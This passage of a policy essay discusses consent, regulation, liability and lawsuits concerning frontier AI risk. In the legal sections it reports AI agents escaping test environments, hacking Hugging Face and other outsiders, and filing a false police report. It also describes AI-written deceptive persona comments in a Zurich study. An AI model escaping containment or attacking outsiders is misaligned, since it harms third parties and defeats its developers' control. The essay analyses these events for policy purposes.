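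Those differences do not mean that people who refuse should always prevail. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch. If healthy people in rich countries could veto it, they would be deciding for people with much more urgent needs. Those needs are a good reason to include the people who have them in the decision, but they do not justify leaving it to a company.

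### The cost of delay

About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the world's population. If AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it was deployed, delaying it by a year would cause as many deaths, on average, as a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points.

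Someone who believes a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 18% should therefore wait, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should not, because a year's research could not reduce it enough to justify the delay. Waiting probably does less harm than this assumes, since new medicines take years to test and distribute. Anyone who also values future generations has a further reason to wait.

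For people who think superintelligence could ever be safe, the losses caused by delay are a good argument against a permanent ban, such as the one Yampolskiy wants. They are a much weaker argument against taking a year or two to ask the public, especially if researchers spend that time making the technology safer.

### If one developer stops, another may continue

AI companies also have reason to think that stopping alone would achieve little, because competitors would take their place. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that this makes sense in theory, and called on the United States and China to press all the leading companies to stop together.

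Suppose a careful company would build a system with a 5% chance of catastrophe, but if it stopped, a careless rival would take the lead and build one with a 10% chance. Stopping would then double everyone's risk. But the company also has to show that its own work does not make the rival hurry. In Häggström's account, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each company could see itself as the safer choice, yet together they created a race. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition among the most severe AI risks.

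Bostrom describes several ways even a government pause could fail. Companies might move their work to less cooperative countries, the military might take over, or enforcement might require an oppressive amount of surveillance. These are strong reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that the public has accepted the risk of continuing. A company that says it would stop if others did also has a reason to campaign for a binding limit on all of them, and doing so would make its statement more believable.

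### Permission from elected governments

Governments often accept risks on behalf of their citizens, and no nuclear plant has the consent of every neighbour. An elected government could permit powerful AI in the same way. It could also refuse, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Yampolskiy found this step promising.

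However, failing to forbid something is not the same as authorising it. In Simmons's boardroom example, silence counted as agreement only because the chairman had asked for objections. Legislators who have never voted on whether companies may build superintelligence have not agreed to it on anyone's behalf. Some opponents have instead gone to court, suing leading AI companies in November 2026. An official decision based mainly on national security is also a poor substitute for a public decision about what danger to accept.

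Even a clear vote in Congress would leave out most of the people at risk. The leading American companies could endanger the whole world, but Americans make up only about 4% of its population. The plantation worker in Borneo would have no more say over these companies' systems than he has over Chinese rockets. One government's permission is therefore a much better justification for risks that stay mostly within its borders, such as those from driverless cars, than for a risk to everyone.

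### What polls and citizens' panels can show

Most polls find more worry than enthusiasm. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported a survey of about 28,000 adults in 25 countries on the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States, so American opinion does not represent opinion worldwide.

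Questions about policy find strong support for limits:

- Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between safety rules and faster development. About 80% wanted the rules even if AI developed more slowly.
- YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns for tighter controls. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.
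- The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who would never accept it. Two of these polls came from campaigners, who had an interest in the wording. Trust also affects the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American survey and found broad support for regulation. Support was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

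None of these polls amounts to consent or formal refusal, because respondents could not authorise anything and nobody first explained the risks and benefits to them in detail. But the polls do make it very hard to claim that the public has tacitly agreed. Most respondents want conditions that nobody has yet met, so a company cannot treat people's use of a chatbot as approval for superintelligence.

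In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people later signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Because the signatories chose themselves, their number is weak evidence of what the public wants. The statement also doesn't define who counts as the public or specify how strong the support must be and who would measure it. Without these details, supporters and opponents could each claim that the same poll proved them right.

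Members of a citizens' panel can become much better informed than people answering a poll. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations for their government's presidency of the Council of the European Union. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also consulted the public. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. These exercises partly meet Hansson's demand that people help to shape a technology, but the participants had no power to stop it.

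Häggström would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. No institution could hold such a vote today. Even if two-thirds voted yes, about 2.7 billion people, counting children, would face a danger they had not accepted. Unlike the residents of Ignace who voted against the waste site, they could not move away. But a minority that blocked the project would deny everyone else treatments that might save their lives. A worldwide majority would have much more authority to make that choice than a company does, but it would owe the minority every precaution that could reduce the risk, including delay for as long as waiting made the technology substantially safer.

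## How the law treats AI risks to people who did not choose them

Under US rules, a rocket launch may expose any member of the public to a risk of at most one in a million. The main AI laws set no comparable limit. They largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and they give the people exposed few ways to influence that decision. Where these laws require consent, it is mostly from people who take part in a test.

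### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control the ones it cannot remove, and inform the organisations that use the system. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who decides. In practice the provider usually does, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems it also certifies that its own product complies.

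A jobseeker therefore has no say in what error rate is acceptable, but she does get some rights once an employer uses such a system. The employer must tell her about it, she can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her, and she can complain to a regulator. These rights help someone who knows that a system was used to assess her, but they would do much less for a town whose water supply failed because of faulty software, since nobody had made a decision about any particular resident.

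Most of these protections are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, lists the new dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office also gained a larger role in enforcement. SAIG noted before the final vote that the changes did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

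| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 9 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

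The ban on intimate images described by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, is unusual because it depends on the consent of the person in the image, who may never have used the system. Requiring consent works here because the harm has one identifiable victim, whom the person making the image could ask. A similar rule would not work for a failure of the water supply, because nobody could ask everyone it might harm.

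### Consent to tests on real people

Under the AI Act, a company that tests an unfinished high-risk system in real life must first get each subject's "freely-given informed consent" (Springlex, *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, 2024). It must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and any inconvenience. Subjects may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to disregard the system's decisions about them.

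The company also needs a national regulator's approval, but a test normally counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reply within 30 days. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. These rules are in a different chapter from the delayed requirements, so they have apparently applied since August 2026.

As an exception, law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its results may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the organisers must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. The ban on negative effects, which takes the place of consent, is strict as written, but a person who does not know about a test would find it hard to report that it harmed her.

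A larger gap concerns bystanders, because the Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test. A volunteer riding in an experimental car participates, but a cyclist passing it probably does not, though the car could injure either of them. Article 60 originally covered only stand-alone systems, according to the earlier text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. Under the new *Article 60a*, on the same site, each member state can allow tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, under rules the state must write.

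Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU kept the AI Act's exclusion for research, testing and development, such as laboratory tests, before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026).

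That distinction depends on laboratory tests staying in the laboratory. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outsiders, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). If it doesn't, a company that contained its agents badly would face lighter rules than one that openly recruited volunteers, which would be odd. Even if it does apply, the consent rules would be of little use here, because nobody can ask the victims of an accident for permission beforehand.

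### General-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

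Under the code, each company defines its own levels of risk, explains how it will decide whether a level is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead only if the model meets these criteria. Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same tests and lawfully make different decisions, because one tolerates more risk. Each company must send the AI Office its general framework and a report on each model.

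One reason to leave the criteria open is that analysts can estimate where rocket debris will fall, but nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A numerical limit might only encourage developers to invent low numbers with as little basis as Mueller's odds of lunar plague. But regulators could still specify which dangerous abilities require particular safeguards, instead of letting each company choose.

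The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The public's main chance to influence the procedure came earlier, when almost a thousand participants from industry, universities and civil society commented on drafts of the code. These participants are not consulted about particular models.

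### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

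California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines what companies have to assess, but it does not prohibit them from releasing a model that carries such a risk. A company that accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe and disclosed it truthfully might well comply. Residents can read a company's safety framework but cannot enforce it, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

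New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so New York, like California, mostly checks whether developers follow procedures they wrote themselves.

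Disclosure is still useful because employees, journalists and voters can compare companies' frameworks, and an honest framework or a prompt incident report would give people a reason to object. But California's incident reports go to officials, who will publish only anonymized summaries once a year. People affected by an incident like an AI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare website might therefore not learn which company was responsible.

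The federal government has gone further than either state, but less openly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

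These actions show that a government can stop a model quickly when it wants to, but not what level of danger it considers acceptable. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and a model that poses no risk in that respect could still endanger people at home. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. By contrast, the FAA publishes its limits for rocket launches and invited comments before adopting the current ones.

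### Bills in Congress

A federal statute could supply the missing public authorisation, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. A bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic support was still pending in mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

Anthropic had also been circulating its own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require model evaluators to hold a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

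A launch operator has to show before the flight that the risk is low enough. Anthropic's draft would instead make the government show that the danger was extreme. If the risk is hard to estimate, whoever has to prove something will often lose, so under this draft the public would bear most of the uncertainty. A company could still defend this arrangement by arguing that officials might otherwise block useful models on vague suspicions.

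The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would change. The wording matters to bystanders because they might be no worse off if one national set of safety rules replaced fifty state sets, but they would lose much more if the override also covered ordinary injury claims.

Democrats won back control of Congress in November and stress the need to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The election has improved the prospects for an AI law, but the law has not changed yet because the new members do not take their seats until January 2027.

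### Why universities need consent and companies often don't

The Common Rule covers research that the US government funds or conducts, and many universities apply similar standards to their other studies. A company that experiments with its own money is usually not covered. The main exceptions are drugs and medical devices, because the FDA requires informed consent no matter who pays for the trial. So the rules depend on who runs an experiment as well as on what it might do to people.

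In 2025 a Swiss experiment with AI showed how weak the rules for universities can be too. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some comments were written as if by a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For one group of replies, the researchers used another model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that person. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that participants had given informed consent.

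A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did neither. Switzerland's law on human research deals mainly with disease and the human body, so a study of online arguments did not need the approval that a drug trial would. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told their members in April 2025. The university then formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish its results.

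The researchers argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known, and that society needs to understand how persuasive AI is before malicious users exploit it. Both points are reasonable, and ethics boards sometimes allow harmless deception if researchers explain it afterwards. But these researchers used invented stories of trauma to try to change people's opinions on sensitive subjects. They also had an alternative. OpenAI had already measured persuasiveness with posts from the same forum by showing AI replies to human evaluators who knew they were judging arguments.

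A company that experiments on its users may face no ethics review. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether happier or sadder posts affected their moods. Academics at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results, but Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review their work, because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data. Facebook relied on its data policy, which users had accepted when they joined. Hardly any of them could have known from it that their emotions might be studied.

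An AI company can make a chatbot more persuasive or more flattering for some of its users and compare the results. It can call this product development rather than research, though consumer law still forbids it to deceive customers. Requiring signed consent for every minor change would be excessive, because most are harmless. A better rule would require the company to get consent whenever a test is risky enough that a university would need consent to run it.

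### Suing after an accident

People who never agreed to a company's terms are in one respect better protected than its customers. OpenAI's terms of service limit what it owes a user to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. A bystander has not accepted that limit or assumed any risk, so she can sue for her full loss. Business customers often promise to cover a developer's legal costs, but that promise affects only which company ultimately pays her.

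Her most likely claim is negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. To decide whether there was a breach, American courts sometimes use a test from Judge Learned Hand's decision in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. It compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

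B < P × L.

Suppose better monitoring would cost $2 million and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI agent causes $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the monitoring would cost, so leaving it out is negligent. If the monitoring cost $8 million, leaving it out would not be negligent, and the victims would get no compensation.

Negligence law leaves victims without compensation for harm from residual risk. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its system still injured someone, the victim has no negligence claim, even though she never accepted the danger and the company profited from it. Even if the company was careless, the victim may struggle to prove it, because the industry has few settled standards and the company holds most of the evidence.

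Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion Co.* (1967), a California appeal court applied it to a ground test of a rocket motor whose vibrations had damaged a neighbour's water supply. Under the modern test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

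Ordinary chatbots would probably fail this test, since more than a billion people use AI. Training an experimental model that is good at hacking is a better candidate, because only a few companies do it. Warnings from those companies' leaders would help a victim show that reasonable care does not remove the danger. The companies could reply that almost all their training runs have hurt nobody. A court might also decide that stealing a database is not physical harm.

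From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will treat software as a product, and companies cannot use contracts to avoid them. An injured bystander can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, but must still show that the product was defective. If the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the bystander bears the residual risk.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

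Liability discourages a company from taking a risk only to the extent that the company could pay for the harm. Suppose an AI accident killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that before going bankrupt. If the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average harm would be $10 billion but the company's average payment would be only $1 billion, so a purely selfish company would not spend $2 billion to prevent it.

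Insurance helps with smaller accidents. US launch operators must be able to cover the largest third-party loss that the FAA considers probable, up to $500 million, and the government may pay some claims above that. AI developers have no similar general duty, and it isn't clear that insurance could work for the worst cases. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

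Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. He would make advanced AI development subject to strict liability and let courts add punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a company risked a much larger one. Suppose an accident costs $1 million, but the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The court could add up to

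$10,000,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = $1,000,000,000.

The company would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still had the money. This is attractive because it charges for risk before the worst harm happens. But it depends on a small accident happening first, and on somebody estimating the 1 in 10,000 figure. The award would also be a thousand times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the loss will rarely be constitutional. Legislators would probably have to create a separate penalty.

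Even Weil's proposal could not compensate anyone after a disaster that killed everyone, so the only useful remedy would be a court order stopping the dangerous activity beforehand.

### The lawsuit to stop new models

Four nonprofit groups asked for such an order on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint describes AI agents that hacked outsiders, tried to break into a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger.

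The nonprofits' legal claim is that the companies broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
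- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also say that the companies have created a public nuisance, which is an interference with the health, property or comfort of the community. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the groups want the court to bar the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit. The order would also bar AI from directing research to create more capable AI.

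Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies' first formal defence may not appear until mid-December or later.

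The complaint opens with the danger and the companies' lack of control rather than the public's lack of consent. That makes legal sense, because neither unfair competition nor public nuisance requires the victims to prove that they withheld consent. Consent could still matter to the defence if the public gave it collectively, through legislation. Under California law, nothing that a statute expressly authorises can be a nuisance. Neither Congress nor the state legislature has voted to permit the development of superintelligence, but if either had, the companies could rely on that vote, at least against the nuisance claim.

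One obstacle for the groups is that private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work, ABC News reports. That argument has a fair chance, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. But it bases the case on the groups' budgets, although their real complaint is about everyone's safety.

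The companies may also argue that the legislature has already dealt with the risk through SB 53 by choosing disclosure instead of a ban. The California Supreme Court held in 1999 that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to condemn conduct the legislature has permitted, but added that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. SB 53 may therefore not protect the companies, because it requires them to report on their risks without expressly authorising them to take those risks.

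The groups' hardest obstacle is the breadth of the order they seek, which would freeze all progress at five companies. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but points out that proving serious risk does not prove that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. AI agents have already attacked outsiders, so the groups are in a stronger position than the people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider, whose fears an American court dismissed as speculative. But a judge could respond to those attacks by ordering better containment, so the groups must show that nothing less than a freeze would protect the public. The order would also leave foreign developers and other American companies free to continue.

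### Narrower cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection supports suing more companies or passing a general law, but it does little to defend the tests.

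Bonta's case is closer to the bystander's complaint than the nonprofits' case is. He argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". His case also looks easier to win, because the attorney general does not need to show that his office lost money, and because a judge could order OpenAI to test its models safely without deciding whether anyone may build more capable ones.

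Other states are trying similar approaches. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards, so the request may have contributed to the pause even without a ruling. Eight more states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, Tuoi Tre News reported.

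A company that slows down can face a lawsuit too. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September, alleging that four developers coordinated to slow AI development and so harmed paying subscribers. Competition law normally protects customers from companies that agree to offer them less, and it has no obvious way to consider bystanders whom such an agreement would make safer. A statute requiring all developers to slow down would largely remove this difficulty, because they would not need an agreement with each other.
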